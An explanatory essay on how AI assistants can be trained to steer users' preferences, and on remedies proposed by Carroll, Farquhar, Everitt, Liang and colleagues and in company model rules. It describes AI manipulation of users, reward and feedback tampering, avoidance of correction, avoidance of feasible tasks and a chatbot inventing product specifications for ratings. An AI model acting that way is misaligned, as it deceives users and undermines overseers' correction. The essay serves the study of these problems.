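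Alice asked her assistant to hold her to a goal, but Derek never asked to be pushed. It seems reasonable to give weight to what people say about how they want to change. Carroll and colleagues accept that their framework can express such wishes only indirectly, because it scores actions rather than changes from one state of mind to another. But few people give such instructions. The clinic manager, for example, never told the assistant whether it could lower their ambitions.

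### Eight ways to choose whose judgement counts

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a designer might train a system to maximise:

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | What it is meant to prevent | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The user's at each moment | Ignoring the person who is living through that moment | Can reward converting the user |
| Final reward | The user's at the end | Relying on views the user has outgrown | Ignores any objection the system has talked the user out of |
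| Initial reward | The user's at the start | Gains from changing the judge | Can lock in bad views or make the later user miserable |
| Natural-shifts reward | The user's as it would have developed without the system | Lock-in, as well as gains from changing the judge | Gives up on improving that development, and can still favour harmful influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | The user's at each moment, but the system must not alter how the user develops | All influence | Forbids good influence too |
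| Myopic reward | The user's now, for the next step only | Plans that pay off later | Allows clickbait and makes the system less capable |
| Privileged reward | That of one version of the user, chosen by the designer | Relying on judgements the designer distrusts | Someone has to choose, and the system may still lead the user away from that version |
| ParetoUD | Every version the user could become | Results that any version finds worse than inaction | Often permits only inaction |

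Derek's case shows why natural-shifts reward isn't safe. If left alone, he never becomes a poet and so never loses his ambition. The objective therefore scores everything by the values he holds while ambitious, and the highest-scoring policy is to push him into poetry.

With a privileged reward, a designer could choose the wisest version of each person, but developers would have to guess that version's ratings. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed relying on what people would want if they knew more and thought faster, and nobody can collect ratings from such people.

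Carroll and colleagues worked out the best policy under each objective for several examples. Under privileged reward, the best policy depends on which version the designer picks. Of the other seven objectives, only constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD lead to policies that influence neither Derek nor Bob, the sceptic whom a system could turn into a conspiracy theorist.

Under those two objectives, an AI trainer also wouldn't nudge Diana to exercise when she is tired and scrolling through her phone on the sofa. She doesn't want to be nudged while she is tired, but once energised, she is glad of the nudges and wants the trainer to keep giving them even when she is tired. Many people would say the trainer should nudge her, although others would call that paternalistic.

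Diana's case and Bob's are mathematically identical, with the same actions, changes of mind and rewards. No objective based only on these features can support nudging Diana but leaving Bob alone. Developers could add the missing facts to the model, such as that the conspiracy theories are false. Carroll and colleagues reply that developers could hardly list everything that matters, especially for a system that must handle any subject. That is a good reason to doubt that a single formula will work, but developers can still write specific rules for cases they understand.

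*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) describes a similar ambiguity in how people's moral judgements change over time. A gradual shift in someone's answers may mean they have stopped considering all the information, in which case a developer might want to ignore it. It may also mean they are working out what they think, in which case their later answers are more trustworthy. The paper suggests weighting old and new answers differently when a change is legitimate, and using methods that tolerate noise when answers vary at random. To choose between these methods, developers need to know why the answers changed, which they can rarely tell from ratings alone.

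### When every version of the user must agree

ParetoUD avoids choosing between versions of the user by giving each of them a veto. Carroll and colleagues call a policy π unambiguously desirable if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(inaction) for every reachable θ,

where EU_θ is the total reward expected by a user in state of mind θ. Every version of the user must consider the policy at least as good as having no system at all. ParetoUD then picks a policy from this set that no other member could improve on for one version without making it worse for another.

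The word "reachable" makes the rule very strict. Suppose an assistant could teach the clinic manager to check its totals against the raw records. Compared with inaction, the manager values these lessons at +2 today and would value them at +5 after learning to check. But the assistant could also have talked the manager into caring only about speed, and that manager would value the lessons at −1. The rule forbids the lessons because some other policy could produce that manager, even though the lessons never would.

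An assistant with more ways to influence someone could produce more versions of that person, any of whom might object to what it does. A rule that every version must accept the assistant's actions is therefore likely to be strictest for the most persuasive assistants. That may be sensible, but it would rule out much of what people use them for. If a system can do nothing that every version accepts, Carroll and colleagues suggest asking whether anyone should build it.

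The rule can also permit influence that looks wrong, because its veto applies to what the assistant achieves and offers little protection against the means. In another example, which Carroll and colleagues admit is rather implausible, Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two, but he always drinks one less than he aims for. An assistant can get him to drink two by making him so anxious about dehydration that he aims for three. Every version of Charlie wants him to drink more, so under ParetoUD the assistant should frighten him. He ends up drinking what he originally wanted, but his own rating of his situation falls from −1 to −5.

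### Giving no credit for changing the user

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) instead try to remove the incentive without deciding which preferences are best. They call a part of the world, such as a person's political beliefs, delicate if it is hard to say what one wants for it and deliberate influence could easily do harm. They train a system on the reward its actions produce, excluding any effect that comes through the delicate part. To calculate this, they score each action as if the delicate part had developed as it would have after some default action.

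In their simplest test, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns a reward of 1 and the short path earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes them in. The researchers' agent calculates its reward as if the person were still on the path, so it gains nothing by pushing them and takes the long path. If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent takes the short path. It can respond to changes in the delicate part, here the person's position, but has no reason to cause them.

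In the clinic example, attempting the analysis earned 0.5 on each turn, while proposing the letter earned 0.3 on the first turn and 0.9 on the second. Suppose training treats what the manager wants as delicate and uses an attempt at the analysis as the default. It would then score the second turn as if the manager still wanted the analysis, so the letter would earn 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8, less than the 1.0 for the attempt.

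A useful question about which spreadsheets to trust also earned 0.3 and then 0.9. It should keep the total reward of 1.2, because the manager's answer improves the analysis without changing what the manager wants. But the same message contains both the answer and the manager's wishes, so if training treated the whole message as delicate, the question's reward would drop to 0.8 as well. Developers would need a reliable way to separate the information users give the assistant from the changes the assistant has caused in them.

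Farquhar and colleagues also tested the method on Krueger and colleagues' simulated news site, where an outer loop copied the most accurate recommenders. They changed the score used for copying so that a recommender got no credit for shifting readers' interests. Interests then drifted more slowly, with no meaningful loss of accuracy and less than 15% more training time. Context swapping, Krueger and colleagues' remedy, slowed the drift at first but eventually increased it.

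A company could try something similar when choosing which assistant to release. It could ask people who had never used a candidate to rate its replies to a fixed set of requests, so that lowering its users' standards would not raise the candidate's ratings.

The main objection is that people can change even when a system has no incentive to change them. Some drift occurred in the simulation even when the recommender chose articles at random. Similarly, people will stop bringing spreadsheets to an assistant that handles them badly, whatever its training rewards. Farquhar and colleagues say their method makes a system safe only if the delicate part is stable, meaning that unintended side effects are unlikely to do harm. They consider proving stability an unsolved problem.

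The calculation is also difficult because a company can't observe what the same manager would have wanted after a different reply. Even experiments can't measure the required effect over more than one step without further assumptions, so the researchers relied on simulation. By contrast, Carroll and colleagues tested penalties in recommender systems that directly discourage preference shifts.

### Tampering with feedback

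Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, study feedback tampering, in which an agent influences how people train or correct its reward function. In their example, an agent moves rocks and diamonds around a grid. Its user wants diamonds, but its reward function wrongly rewards rocks until the agent visits the user, who corrects it. The agent can also edit the reward function directly. An ordinary agent makes it reward both rocks and diamonds, then collects both.

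One remedy is for the agent to judge future outcomes by its present reward function, so that it gains nothing from a more generous function later. But if the agent also considers how a correction would change its later behaviour, it has a reason to avoid the user and protect its mistaken goal. Everitt and colleagues therefore consider an agent that ignores this effect when it plans, and so neither seeks nor avoids correction.

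Ordinary RLHF already does something similar within each round, because the reward model stays fixed while the assistant trains against it. The protection weakens when a company collects new ratings from people who have been using the assistant and trains a new reward model on those ratings.

Another remedy is to make the reward depend on something the agent can't influence. The agent could treat feedback as evidence about what the user really wants. Manipulating the user would then only make that evidence less reliable. Or the agent could maximise the reward function that the user would have chosen if the agent had followed some safe, fixed policy. Neither approach gives the agent a reason to corrupt the feedback, though Everitt and colleagues note that an agent seeking information might still interrogate people forcefully.

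These results are theoretical, and they depend on assumptions that don't hold for assistants. One is that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions, which is plausible when the reward function is a program on a computer. But the person who rates an assistant's answers also sets its next task, so lowering the clinic manager's standards changes what the manager asks for as well as how they rate the answer.

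The researchers also assume a fixed task. If an assistant teaches the manager to want more rigorous analysis, a system that relies on what the manager would have wanted without those lessons may ignore the improvement. Designers of a system that treats feedback as evidence have to specify in advance how honest feedback differs from manipulated feedback.

### Rating advice after the outcome

Alternatively, a company could wait to ask for a rating until people know how things turned out. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with chatbots that help people choose what to buy. A larger language model played the customers. In ordinary training, the customer rated the chatbot right after deciding. In the delayed version, the larger model first simulated the result of the decision, such as whether a television had the resolution the customer needed, and then the customer rated the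 chatbot. The simulated result didn't depend on what the chatbot had said, so the chatbot couldn't gain by creating false hopes.

When chatbots were trained on immediate ratings, customers' satisfaction rose while the real value of their choices fell. One such chatbot claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did, whereas the chatbot trained on later ratings said that none of the televisions had it.

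Liang and colleagues then had 200 people each shop with one of two versions of Llama-3-8B. Ratings are out of 5. Value is −1 for a purchase that doesn't meet the person's requirement, 0 for no purchase and up to 1 for the cheapest suitable product.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on later ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
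| Average value of the choice | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate (buyers returning the item) | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots were almost equally popular at first, so a company that looked only at immediate ratings would have had no reason to prefer the honest one. This is good evidence that delayed feedback can remove a reward for deception, at least when the truth comes out soon and is easy to check.

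Delayed feedback makes steering harder to catch. Each participant in the study had a fixed requirement, so the chatbot couldn't lower anyone's standards. Outside the study, a user's standards may have changed by the time they give a later rating. If Alice rates her assistant a year later, after her doctor's report, she may still be content. Final reward has the same weakness.

The second rating may also miss harm to people who give up. In the study, people who bought nothing learned nothing more before rating the chatbot again. A chatbot that talked someone out of a suitable purchase would therefore not have been corrected, and neither would the booking assistant that cast doubt on users' plans. To catch this, the simulation would have to show people what they missed. For example, the clinic manager would need to see the analysis the assistant could have produced before rating its offer of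 a letter.

Liang and colleagues note that a simple simulation may not capture long chains of cause and effect. A company could wait for real outcomes instead of simulating them, such as next winter's missed appointments, but it would get far fewer ratings, and many other things would have affected those outcomes by then.

### What companies have promised

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish rules for how their models should behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) says the company's rules include a commitment to optimise replies for "user benefit and not revenue or non-beneficial time-on-site". Under the same rules, models should avoid sycophancy by default.

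Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) deals more directly with reliance, warning that it is easy to build technology that serves people's short-term interest "to their long-term detriment". Anthropic wants people to return to Claude as they would to a caring friend, because it does them good and not because they feel compelled. It wants Claude to take more care over dependence when someone has said they want to improve their own abilities, or when Claude can reasonably infer that dependence isn't in their interest. If a person relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give it while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support.

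These rules address compulsive use and unhealthy dependence better than they address steering. A manager who comes back each week for a letter feels no compulsion and spends little time on the site. The promise to optimise for user benefit would cover this case only if the company measures benefit by something other than the manager's ratings. The word "non-beneficial" also doesn't specify whose judgement of the benefit counts, which is also unclear in the eight objectives.

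A rule can influence training if the company makes it part of the reward. Anthropic describes its constitution as a crucial part of how it trains Claude, but warns that Claude's outputs "might not always adhere" to the constitution's ideals. Over two turns, proposing the letter earned the assistant 0.2 more than attempting the analysis. Suppose another model checks replies against the rules and deducts a penalty when it detects the assistant avoiding a feasible task. If it detects a quarter of such cases, the penalty must exceed 0.8 to outweigh the gain. If it detects none, no penalty is large enough. The filters in the booking experiment missed much of the discouragement.

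Published rules also give staff and outsiders a standard for judging whether a behaviour is a fault. OpenAI acknowledges that training "can inadvertently teach behavior inconsistent with the Model Spec". It says it treats such cases as serious bugs and may respond by changing either the behaviour or the rules.

*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents OpenAI's tests of how well its models follow the rules in a small number of representative scenarios. Such scenarios can show whether a model flatters someone or refuses a reasonable request, but not whether months of use have changed what people ask for.

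OpenAI's promise about revenue and time on site limits what the company trains for, as well as how the model should reply. To address steering, a company could similarly promise not to credit a reply for the ratings of later requests until the assistant had completed the user's original task. The reply that proposed the letter would then get no credit for the letter's 0.9, but a useful question would still get full credit for the 0.9 given to the analysis that followed. Someone other than the assistant would have to decide which tasks were impossible, so that training didn't punish the assistant for honestly saying it couldn't do them.
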